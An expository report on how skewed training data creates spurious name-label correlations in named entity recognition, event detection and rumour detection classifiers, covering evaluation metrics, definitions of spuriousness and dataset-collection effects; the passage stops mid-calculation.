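# How long-tailed label distributions in training data produce spurious entity-label correlations in neural text classifiers

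## Names, labels and skewed training data

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels from a fixed list to pieces of text, such as a topic to an article or a type to a name. Most are now neural networks, which learn the task from examples that people have labelled. Those examples rarely cover all the labels evenly, and they rarely show a name with every label it can have. *Uncovering Main Causalities for Long-tailed Information Extraction* (Nan, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports that the name "Gardens" appears 13 times as a location and only twice as an organisation in the training set of OntoNotes 5.0, a large collection of labelled text.

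A classifier can get most of those fifteen examples right by labeling "Gardens" a location every time. This shortcut works when the text is about a place, but it fails on a sentence such as "Gardens reported a loss for the third quarter" (an invented example), where the other words show that the name refers to a company. Nan and colleagues call the learned link between "Gardens" and location a spurious correlation because the word does not by itself indicate a location. Researchers disagree about when such a link deserves the term.

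Nan and colleagues blame long-tailed label distributions, in which a few labels have most of the examples and many labels have few. But the 13 to 2 count is for one name, not for all examples of the two labels. A name can occur mostly under one label even when every label in the dataset is common, and a rare label can have names that occur under no other label. So when a classifier gets "Gardens" wrong, the cause may be that the right label is rare or that the name is unevenly distributed across labels. These causes need different fixes, and most of the difficulty is in working out which one is responsible.

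### The tasks and the datasets

Three tasks come up repeatedly, all of them forms of information extraction, which turns running text into structured records.

Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and gives each one a type. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder use the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", where "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" is a person and "Baghdad" is a location. The words that name an entity are called a mention, and the rest of the sentence is its context.

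Event detection similarly labels events by type. It attaches each label to a trigger, the word that most clearly expresses the event. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Bill Gates founded Microsoft in 1975", where the trigger is "founded" and the event type is Found.

Relation extraction labels the relation between two or more entities. In an example from Nan and colleagues, a system given "Paris is in France" should produce the triple (Paris, is in, France).

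In practice the first two tasks often come down to giving every word a label, with one extra label for words that belong to no name or trigger. Most of the evidence on them comes from four datasets:

- CoNLL-2003, for named entity recognition: Reuters news stories from 1996, with four types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous) and about 23,500 labelled names in the English training set.
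- OntoNotes 5.0, for named entity recognition: roughly 1.5 million words of English, plus Chinese and Arabic, from news, broadcasts, telephone calls, the web and the Bible. Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues (2012), in *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, define 11 types of name and 7 types of value, such as dates and sums of money. "Location" is narrower here than it sounds, since countries, cities and states have a type of their own, and so do buildings and airports.
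- ACE2005, for event detection: a corpus that Walker, Strassel and colleagues (2006), in *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus*, drew from sources including broadcasts, newsgroups and weblogs. Its English part has 599 documents, 33 event types and 5,349 labelled triggers.
- MAVEN, for event detection: 4,480 English Wikipedia documents with 168 event types and 118,732 labelled triggers.

### How a word and its sentence become a score

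The standard tool for these tasks is an encoder, a network that converts each word of a text into a vector, or list of numbers. The best known is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is old by the field's standards but still widely used. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance*, Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim (2026) describe the event detection literature as still dominated by encoders, typically BERT models.

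BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a starting vector. This vector is the sum of one part for the token itself, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. At this stage the token part for "Gardens" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens, to the left and right. For "Gardens", the last layer outputs a single vector $h$, of 768 numbers in the smaller version, that depends on both the word and its surroundings.

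An output layer turns $h$ into scores. It holds a vector of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$, and the score of a label is the product of the two vectors. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. This calculation does not separate the name from its context. If the weights for location respond strongly to the part of $h$ that comes from the token "Gardens", the classifier can predict location whatever the sentence is about, but if they respond mainly to the part that comes from the neighbouring words, the context determines the prediction.

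Both a name and its context can be good evidence of an entity's type. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, use the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". A reader can tell from the name that Nicholas Romanov is a person, because Nicholas is a common first name and "-ov" is a common Slavic ending. The rest of the sentence is also enough, because only a person can abdicate a throne. Some contexts fix the type completely, such as "The CEO of X resigned", where X has to be an organisation, but many others leave it open.

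Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of BERT on CoNLL-2003 to measure how much words and their context each contribute. The full model reached an F1 score of 92.5 (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of names found). A version trained and tested on isolated words scored 80.3, and one that saw only the context, with the word hidden, scored 51.6. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label from the training data scored 67.7.

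The name clearly matters a great deal, but the gap between 80.3 and 51.6 probably overstates how much. Agarwal and colleagues trained the word-only version for its task, whereas they hid the word from the context-only version only at test time, using a placeholder it had not been trained on. The gap is also much smaller on MUC-6, an older news dataset, where the word alone scored 76.5 and the context alone 73.5. In both datasets, about 64% of the words in test names also occur in the training data, so this overlap can hardly explain the difference between them. A more likely reason is that the context in MUC-6 gives the model clearer clues. In its test set, 35% of the person names follow a title such as "Mr.", compared with under 3% in CoNLL-2003.

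### The long tail of labels and the long tail of names

*A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) describes a long-tailed label distribution as one in which a small number of head classes have many data points and the remaining tail classes have very few. The ACE2005 dataset is a steep example. *GLEN* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single type, attack, accounts for 28.8% of the dataset's events, and that the ten most common types account for 79.4%. That leaves about 1,100 triggers for the other 23 types, an average of roughly 48 each.

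Henning and colleagues cite an experiment on artificially skewed named entity data in which a model needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that 20 of the 33 event types in ACE2005 have fewer than 100 examples, including any set aside for testing.

MAVEN's events look much less concentrated in the most common types than ACE2005's. *ECPO* (2026) lists the most common types in a processed version of MAVEN-ERE, an extension of MAVEN. The largest, Causation, has only 3.61% of the events, and the top ten together have 28.2%. This is partly because MAVEN has more types, so ten types are only 6% of its list but nearly a third of ACE2005's. The rare types are a better guide to the imbalance. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the natural imbalance of the data, and 29% of MAVEN's types have 100 training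 examples or fewer. MAVEN therefore has a long tail too, but its rare types have more examples than ACE2005's.

Names also have a long-tailed distribution, which need not match that of the labels. *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* (2026) examines Naamapadam, a dataset of news in eleven Indian languages with three labels: person, organisation and location. More than 90% of its distinct names appear fewer than five times. Many of these languages have rich word endings, so one name can take many written forms. This inflates the figure, and the share in English may well be lower. Even so, a dataset can have few labels, each with thousands of examples, and still contain most names only a handful of times. If a name occurs only twice, both times as a location, the training data has no example of that name meaning something else.

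The English training set of CoNLL-2003 has 7,140 locations, 6,600 persons, 6,321 organisations and 3,438 miscellaneous names, so its most common label is only about twice as frequent as its rarest. If a model trained on it relies too heavily on names, rare labels are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Micro F1, macro F1 and mean recall

Whether a long tail shows up in a test result depends on the score. Take one label, say organisation. The true positives (TP) are the organisations that the model labels correctly, the false positives (FP) are other things that it labels as organisations, and the false negatives (FN) are the organisations that it misses or labels as something else. Precision is the share of the model's "organisation" answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real organisations that it finds, TP / (TP + FN). F1 combines the two, in the form that Harbecke,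 Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, give:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Scores for several labels can be combined in different ways. Micro F1 pools the counts of all labels and applies the formula once, so every example has equal weight. Macro F1 applies the formula to each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Mean recall averages the labels' recalls. All three normally exclude the label for words that are not names or triggers, because it is by far the most common and would outweigh the rest.

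Suppose a test set has 1,000 names: 600 persons, 350 locations and 50 organisations. Model A finds every name and labels the persons and locations correctly, but it labels all 50 organisations as locations. Across all labels, it has 950 true positives, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, which makes a micro F1 of 95.0. Its F1 is 100 for persons, 93.3 for locations (the 50 mislabelled organisations count as false positives) and 0 for organisations, so its macro F1 is 64.4. Its recall is 100 for persons, 100 for locations and 0 for organisations, with a mean of 66.7. A reader who saw only the micro F1 would not know that the model mislabels every organisation.

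Real models show the same pattern. Harbecke and colleagues compared two relation extraction systems, RECENT and PTR, on TACRED, a dataset in which the most common relation in the test set is 250 times as frequent as the rarest. The systems' micro F1 scores were close, at 71.5 and 72.5, but their macro F1 scores were 43.1 and 60.3. Micro F1 can hide such differences, so Nan and colleagues report macro F1 and mean recall instead, and split the labels by number of training examples. With BERT on ACE2005, they measured a macro F1 of 76.8 for labels with many examples and 48.9 for those with few. Al Monsur and colleagues tested four newer models on MAVEN, including versions of the language models Llama and Qwen, and all four did worst on the event types with the fewest examples.

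Macro F1 has its own weakness because a tiny class can change it a lot. In SemEval, another relation dataset that Harbecke and colleagues used, one of the 18 scored classes has a single test example, which can change the average by up to 5.6 points.

A more serious limit affects names like "Gardens". Suppose Model B labels 995 of the same 1,000 names correctly, and the other five are organisations whose names the training data mostly label as locations. These five are the only names in the test set whose correct label differs from their usual training label, so Model B gets every such name wrong.

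| | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: never answers "organisation" | 95.0 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Model B: wrong on all five names that go against their usual label | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.7 |

Model A scores poorly on macro F1 and mean recall. Model B scores very well on both, although it failed every time the name and the context disagreed. Both metrics average over labels, so they do not isolate how a model treats particular names, which is where Model B's fault lies. A model can therefore score poorly on tail classes without relying on names, or score well while relying on them.

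## Deciding when a correlation between a name and a label is an error

An auditor can count failures like Model B's only after deciding which uses of a name are errors, and researchers have no agreed rule for deciding. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field lacks a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link. More often, researchers asked whether a correlation holds on new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is one a human would use (53).

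Four cases show where the definitions part ways. The sentences about Philadelphia and Washington are invented.

- "James won the league." Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, use this sentence to show that a name can be the only key to its type. With "Arsenal" in place of "James", the right label would be organisation.
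- "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture." This sentence comes from the same authors' collection of misleading examples. The name suggests a person, but the other words exclude one, and Obama here is a Japanese city.
- "Philadelphia had a bad winter." In CoNLL-2003, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, city names such as Philadelphia tend to stand for sports teams and so count as organisations. People who see the name alone call it a location. The sentence fits either reading.
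- "Washington opposed the plan." Suppose the training data has ten examples of Washington as a person and ten as a location. The sentence does not show which one the writer had in mind.

### Treating every correlation as suspect

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in a language understanding task no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. With $K$ labels, every feature $x_i$ and label $y$ must satisfy

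$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

and any departure from this is a spurious correlation. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually goes with praise, but a competent speaker knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

All four names fail this test. CoNLL-2003 has four labels, so each label would need 25% of a name's examples. "James", "Obama" and "Philadelphia" each have one label in the large majority of their examples. "Washington" is split evenly between person and location, so it would pass only if those were the dataset's only labels.

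Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that one can relax the rule from uniformity to independence. A name then correlates with a label only if it changes that label's probability ($p(y \mid x_i) \neq p(y)$). *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses this version. It also separates the correlations in the data from those the model relies on, which may be only some of them.

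In long-tailed data, the choice between uniformity and independence can change which names are flagged as errors. Suppose that 90% of the names in a dataset are locations and 10% are organisations. A name with 18 examples as a location and two as an organisation is far from uniform, but it has the same proportions as the dataset. If a classifier leans towards location for this name, the rarity of organisations is enough to explain it. A name with ten examples of each is uniform, yet it is an organisation five times as often as the average name. The uniform rule therefore flags the first name, even though its skew comes from the dataset's overall label distribution, and misses the second.

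Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They also exempt some cues that almost always go with one label. For example, a phrase beginning with "of" attaches to the verb "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions, so they do not count that correlation as an artifact. This exemption depends on knowledge of English, which the counts do not contain. "James" might qualify for the same exemption because it is a name for persons, but on the counts alone "Obama" would qualify too.

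Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, consider a dataset built to satisfy the rule. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each of the four words occurs once under each label, as the rule requires. A model can still memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) notes the same limit in the statistical test that Gardner and colleagues propose, which looks at features one at a time. Balancing word pairs as well would remove the "very good" shortcut, but balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave the model nothing to learn.

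### Names that are irrelevant and names that are necessary

Eisenstein shows that a word can predict a label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that the reverse is also possible. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" does not alter the sentiment. Now suppose writers use a negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. "Delicious" can then occur equally often under both labels, because "wasn't delicious" is negative. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" in any one of these sentences would reverse its sentiment.

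Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label without affecting it, and argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the task. The method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds candidate correlations in how training changes a model's weights, but it also needs a person to judge which are worth removing.

For some tasks that judgement is easy. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment with film reviews in which certain actors' names went with one sentiment in the training data. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every test review that paired an actor with the opposite sentiment. An actor's name does not decide whether a review is favourable, so the model should ignore it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious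 Correlations*, put the requirement formally. Let $Z$ be the information that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, almost everywhere,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Replacing one actor's name with another in a film review shouldn't change the predicted label, but replacing a name in entity recognition sometimes should. A model that gave the names in "James won the league" and "Arsenal won the league" the same label would be wrong about one of them, because James is a person and Arsenal is a team.

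Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to measure the difference. Let $L(w, c)$ be the correct label when the word $w$ stands in the context $c$, and let $w'$ be another word that fits the same context. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that inserting it into a text with a different label would produce the label in question:

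$$PN = P\big(L(w', c) \neq y \mid L(w, c) = y\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(L(w, c) = y \mid L(w', c) \neq y\big)$$

They then average over contexts and define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - PS$. An actor's name in a review has low PN and low PS, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" has high PN and low PS in many tasks, because a reader needs it to determine the label but can't determine the label from it alone.

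Names in entity recognition mostly behave like "not". In the sentence about the league, "James" is necessary because many replacements would change the label. It is also sufficient because replacing "Arsenal" with "James" makes the label person. In the Fukui sentence, "Obama" has a PS of zero for person because no name can make that sentence's subject a person. "Philadelphia" and "Washington" are both necessary in their sentences, but "Washington" is not sufficient for either of its labels. Training counts don't affect whether a name is necessary or sufficient in any of these examples.

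Averaging over contexts hides these differences. Even "James" becomes partly spurious, because using it as the subject of "is located in Fukui Prefecture" would not make that subject a person. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how models represent concepts, instead calls a feature spurious when it is predictive but not causally necessary. This definition suits names better when applied to one sentence at a time, because "Obama" still counts as spurious but "James" does not.

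The distinction also determines how to test a model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, separates invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should flip the label. Joshi and colleagues add that for a necessary feature, the test has to keep the feature and change its context, which can introduce new difficulties. They tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to predict that it does when the two sentences share many words. On high-overlap pairs where the right answer was no, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 93.6% in one test set and 56.2% in another. The harder set contained constructions rare in the training data, such as certain passives. So a model that mislabels a sentence containing "Obama" may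 be relying on the name, or it may be failing to handle the rest of the sentence.

### When a name is good evidence

Readers routinely use names to infer what an entity is, and often have to. Schwartz and Stanovsky call the default reading of an expression its fallback meaning, and argue that using it when the context provides little information is central to understanding language. Balancing a dataset removes such defaults. Balancing "James" across the CoNLL-2003 labels would require as many places and companies called James as people, and a model trained on the result would have no basis for labelling "James won the league". Even Nan and colleagues, who call the link between "Gardens" and location spurious, describe the entity as an important clue and give it extra weight in their method.

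Agarwal and colleagues tested how well people could identify an entity's type without seeing its name. They took 200 sentences that a context-only model had labelled wrongly, hid the entity word in each and asked three people for its type. The majority answer was right for 23.5% of the sentences and wrong for 55.5%, and the remaining 21% had no majority. When people saw only the word, they were right in 66% of the same cases. Choosing sentences that the context-only model had got wrong biased the sample against context. On 20 sentences that the model had labelled correctly, the majority was right 85% of the time. Still, the results make it hard to treat every use of a name as an error.

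A default can also come from an unrepresentative dataset. Checking whether the correlation holds in other data can reveal this. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examines a training method based on the assumption that spurious correlations vary between sources of data while relevant ones stay the same. The link between "Philadelphia" and organisation would fail such a check, because it is strong in sports reports and weaker in other text. The link between "Obama" and person would probably pass, since it holds in almost any collection of news, but it gives the wrong answer in the Fukui sentence.

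Sometimes neither the name nor the context is enough to determine the label, as with "Washington opposed the plan". Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that models should then abstain or ask for more information. They gave RoBERTa-large a review saying only that, to the writer's great surprise, a film had turned out differently than expected. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

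### A working criterion

For an audit of names, the most useful rule is that the model errs when the context settles the label for a competent reader and the name changes the prediction. Let $n$ be the name, $c$ the context and $f(n, c)$ the model's prediction. If the reader would choose label $y$ whichever plausible name stood in the gap, the model errs on $n$ when

$$f(n, c) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad f(n', c) = y$$

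for other plausible names $n'$. This is the invariance that Veitch and colleagues define, but the auditor demands it only in sentences where the name is not needed.

| Definition | James | Obama | Philadelphia | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word may predict a label | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious, unless there are only two labels |
| A name must suffice in every context | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
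| The correlation must hold in other datasets | Accepted | Accepted | Spurious | Depends on the datasets |
| The name must be necessary in this sentence | Accepted | Spurious | Accepted | Accepted |
| Working criterion | No error | Error if the name leads to "person" | No error | No error |

Comparing predictions across names also helps separate the possible causes of an error. If the model predicts "person" for "Obama" but "location" for most other names in the same sentence, the rarity of locations cannot be the whole explanation. If it predicts a wrong label whatever the name, the correct label may be too rare or the context too difficult. Label rarity and name association can also combine, because a rare label may start with such a low score that even a weak association between the name and another label changes the prediction.

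The comparison can also reveal correct answers that depend on the name. Suppose the model labels "Kyoto" a location in the Fukui sentence but gives most unfamiliar names another label. Its answer for "Kyoto" is right, but it depends on the name, and an accuracy score would count it like any other correct answer.

Readers may agree on the most likely label even when the context allows others, so their agreement does not show that the context settles the label. In one sentence from the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the hidden word came just before "'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini". Most readers chose person, but the word was "Italy". It is safer to ask readers which labels they can rule out. The Fukui sentence rules out a person, so "person" is an error there. Even this sentence does not fully settle the label, though, because a company can also be located in a prefecture.

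The competent reader also has to know the labelling rules. In OntoNotes 5.0, cities share a type with countries and states and do not count as locations, so a reader who called the city of Obama a "location" there would be wrong. Bell and Wang object more broadly to human standards because people differ, citing evidence that findings about visual perception change when researchers repeat the studies in other societies. Knowledge of names and places surely varies at least as much.

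The criterion leaves out every sentence whose context does not settle the label. If a model trained on sports news labels Philadelphia an organisation in an article about snowfall, and the sentence is ambiguous, the answer is wrong but the criterion does not count it. An auditor has to record such mismatches between the training data and the world separately. The criterion also does not account for harm or for changes in confidence that leave the predicted label the same. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend defaults but make an exception for social biases, where developers may want to prevent a correlation from influencing predictions even if it is common in real text.

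Readers' judgements are also expensive, and some researchers use label counts instead. *Padārtha* (2026), a test of entity recognition in classical Sanskrit, identifies the 1,227 mentions whose correct label differs from the name's most frequent label. Models trained for the task gave the wrong label to 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions, at least as often as they gave the right one. Using label counts requires no extra readers, but some of the sentences may not contain enough context for a person to do better than the models.

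## How collecting a dataset ties names to labels

A name's label counts depend partly on how people use the name and partly on how the dataset's makers found and labelled their texts. Either could have produced the 13 to 2 split for "Gardens". Nan and colleagues trace correlations between names and labels to selection bias, a difference between a dataset and the texts it is meant to represent. In their account, selection produces a long tail of labels, which misleads the model. But selection can also tie a name to a label directly, even when every label is equally common.

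### How choosing examples links unrelated variables

Veitch and colleagues explain the effect with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Let $Y$ be the label, $Z$ a feature that should not matter, and $S$ the event that an example enters the dataset. $Y$ and $Z$ need not affect each other. It is enough that both affect $S$:

$$Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$$

Their example is a training set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies might get that many, but only excellent horror films would. Genre then predicts quality in the training set, even if horror films in general are no better than romantic comedies.

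Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad films in each of two genres, romantic comedy and horror. The rule keeps 80% of the romantic comedies, good or bad, but 60% of the good horror films and 10% of the bad ones. The dataset then has 80 good and 80 bad romantic comedies, but 60 good and 10 bad horror films. A model trained on it could learn that good horror films outnumber bad ones six to one, when the two are equally common.

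The same reasoning applies to names. For a name $e$ and two labels $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives the odds in the dataset as the odds in all the texts it stands for, multiplied by a ratio of selection chances:

$$\frac{P(a \mid e, S=1)}{P(b \mid e, S=1)} = \frac{P(a \mid e)}{P(b \mid e)} \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid a, e)}{P(S=1 \mid b, e)}$$

If collectors choose texts by name alone, the last ratio is one and the name keeps its natural odds. If they choose by label alone, for instance by collecting extra examples of organisations, the ratio is the same for every name, so the odds for all names shift by the same factor. Selection ties a particular name to a label when a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on the combination of name and label, as it does for bad horror films.

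Veitch and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which a third variable affects both of the others. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, which would give book reviews both a warmer tone and more "helpful" votes. In news, the third variable can be the topic. Sports reports are more likely than other news to mention Philadelphia, and more likely to use the name for a team. Dataset makers determine the strength of that link when they decide how many sports reports to include, although they do not create it.

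Both mechanisms can create a correlation even when the name has no bearing on the label, as in rumour detection. In entity recognition, where names are often real evidence for the label, selection usually strengthens or weakens an existing correlation.

### The period and source of the texts

Written news is the largest kind of source in OntoNotes 5.0, with 625,000 English words in the count by Weischedel and colleagues. About a third of a million words come from a single newspaper, the Wall Street Journal of around 1989, according to Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013) in *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes*. They note that the entities and events in the news differ between sources and change over time within the same source. They attribute much of the accuracy that models lose on a new source to these differences, because models rely on the words for these entities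 and events as their most salient cues, but they do not test this explanation.

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) looked for signs of selection bias in trained models. The share of girls among newborns hardly changes from year to year, but the share of women among Wikipedia's biographies does change, because women in earlier periods had less access to the resources that lead to fame. A model trained on such texts learns $P(Y \mid X, S=1)$, the probability of a label among the selected texts, but its users want $P(Y \mid X)$.

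McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences such as "She was a teenager, in 1953" with the pronoun hidden and the year varied from 1801 to 2011. Female pronouns became more likely as the year advanced, with a correlation above 0.75. This fits the selection account but does not establish it, since McMilin based the causal graph on intuition and general knowledge, and both models' training data included much besides biographies.

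A second comparison comes closer to isolating the source. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that people had shared on Reddit, while BERT's did not. When McMilin replaced the years with the names of Reddit forums, the link between forum and gender was roughly five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. The two models also differ in other ways, and McMilin calls for more robust tests.

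A correlation that comes from the period can also reverse. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, studied fake news on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Only 3% of the 29 items from 2010 to 2017 that mention Donald Trump were fake, which can only mean one item. In 2018, 67% of 144 items were. Trump is the only politician among the ten names they list. The others are places, companies and celebrities, and several of them changed just as sharply:

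| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Items, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| McDonald | 24 | 54% | 53 | 100% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |

The share of fake items in the dataset as a whole changed much less, from 25% in the training set, which covers 2010 to 2017, to 20% in 2018. Zhu and colleagues chose these names as examples, and some of the counts are very small, so the table does not show how common such reversals are. About half of the earlier "Beijing" items are fake, which is twice the average for the training set, so the name is less neutral than its nearly even split suggests.

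### Collecting posts by event

In rumour datasets, the collection method pairs names with labels. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, audited Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, three collections of Twitter posts labelled as true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours or non-rumours. The makers of such datasets start from a newsworthy event, often one that a fact-checking site such as Snopes has covered. They take keywords from the claim, search for posts that contain them and keep the influential ones. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post found this way is labelled with the verdict on the event.

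The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Its 80 posts make up more than a fifth of the 372 posts labelled "True", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". The name is linked to the label because the dataset's makers searched for one event and gave all the results the same label. A false rumour about Walker would be in the dataset only if they had chosen that rumour as an event too. A search for his name alone would have returned true and false posts roughly in the proportions found on Twitter.

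That verdict can be wrong for an individual post. Snopes judged a claim about the MH17 air disaster false because the image was fake. The search for "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" also found a post linking to an authentic Reuters photograph, but Twitter15 labels that post "False" too.

The five largest events cover 96% of the PHEME posts that Wu and Hooi used, and events with more than five posts cover over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16. If researchers split the posts at random, posts about the same event end up in both the training and test data, sometimes with identical text.

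To see how much this helps, Wu and Hooi kept each event entirely in one part of the data and retested eight existing systems:

| Dataset | Accuracy, events mixed | Accuracy, events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

The four labels are almost equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The drop is smaller on PHEME, whose makers labelled each post separately, which fits the idea that giving every post about an event the same label makes the problem worse. But the comparison is weak because PHEME has only nine events, while Twitter15 has 298. The drops also reflect other features that posts about one event share, such as duplicated sentences and topic words, so how much of each drop is due to names is unknown.

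Merging posts from several sources balanced the labels in Twitter15 and Twitter16 but created a new correlation between source and label. In Twitter16, all the posts from one source are true, and they spread quickly and attract relatively few interactions. A model that uses data on how posts spread could learn to recognise the source instead of whether the rumour is true.

### Labels from dictionaries and from habit

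Giving an event's verdict to every post that matches its keywords is labelling by lookup. Builders of entity datasets can also do this with a dictionary of names, called a gazetteer. A program finds each listed name in the text and gives it the listed type. If the dictionary lists "France" only as a location, the program will also label the surname of the novelist Anatole France as a location. The name then has the same label in every training example, whatever it refers to, and adding more text labelled this way will not change that.

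Naamapadam, the collection of Indian-language news, shows how hard it is to label such names automatically. *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* reports that the dataset's semi-automated labels contain impossible sequences, such as a name that begins as a location and continues as an organisation. There are 2,215 in the Punjabi data and about 2,100 in the Hindi, which the paper attributes to word structure and to place names that are also surnames. These counts are small next to the 463,000 Punjabi and 985,000 Hindi training examples, but they exclude surnames labelled as locations from beginning to end, because those sequences are valid.

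Human annotators can make the same mistake by giving a familiar name its usual label without reading the sentence closely. In *Annotation Errors and NER*, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024) looked for errors in the English part of OntoNotes 5.0 and corrected some of this kind, such as "Cantonese" labelled as a nationality when it meant the language, and parks labelled as locations when the guidelines class them as facilities. According to an account of the project that they quote, annotators labelled the names in a single pass, although the release notes report at least 90% agreement between annotators.

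Such errors look rare. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected about 8% of the names, mostly by changing where a name begins or ends. Only 546 of the 81,828 names in the training set (0.7%) stayed the same name but received a new type.

Their methods would miss many errors of habit. One search looked for words with a label other than their usual one. It would catch "Windsor" labelled as a date but miss "Chinese" labelled as a nationality in a sentence about the language, because nationality is that word's usual label. They also checked every name labelled as a language, law, event or product, but this cannot find a language labelled as something else. The true number of habitual errors is therefore probably higher, and an auditor has to read examples with the expected label to find them.

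### Separating label skew from the name's own skew

All these routes leave their mark on the same counts, but the counts can still show how much of a name's skew comes from the labels in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $a$ for a name $e$ is

$$P(a \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(e)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for label $b$ removes $P(e)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

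$$\log\frac{P(a \mid e)}{P(b \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} + \log\frac{P(e \mid a)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

The first term on the right is label skew, which is the same for every name. The second varies by name and compares the name's share of the examples with label $a$ to its share of those with label $b$. Without logarithms, the odds for a name are the ratio of the label totals multiplied by a factor specific to that name. The calculations below are original to this report and use published counts.

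**"Gardens".** Nan and colleagues give 13 examples as a location and two as an organisation, but not the totals for the two labels. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala report how far their corrections changed each total, both as a number and as a percentage, so the original totals can be worked out. They removed 49 organisations, or 0.38%, from the training set, which must have had about 12,900. They removed 67 locations, or 4.43%, which gives about 1,510. With natural logarithms, the identity becomes

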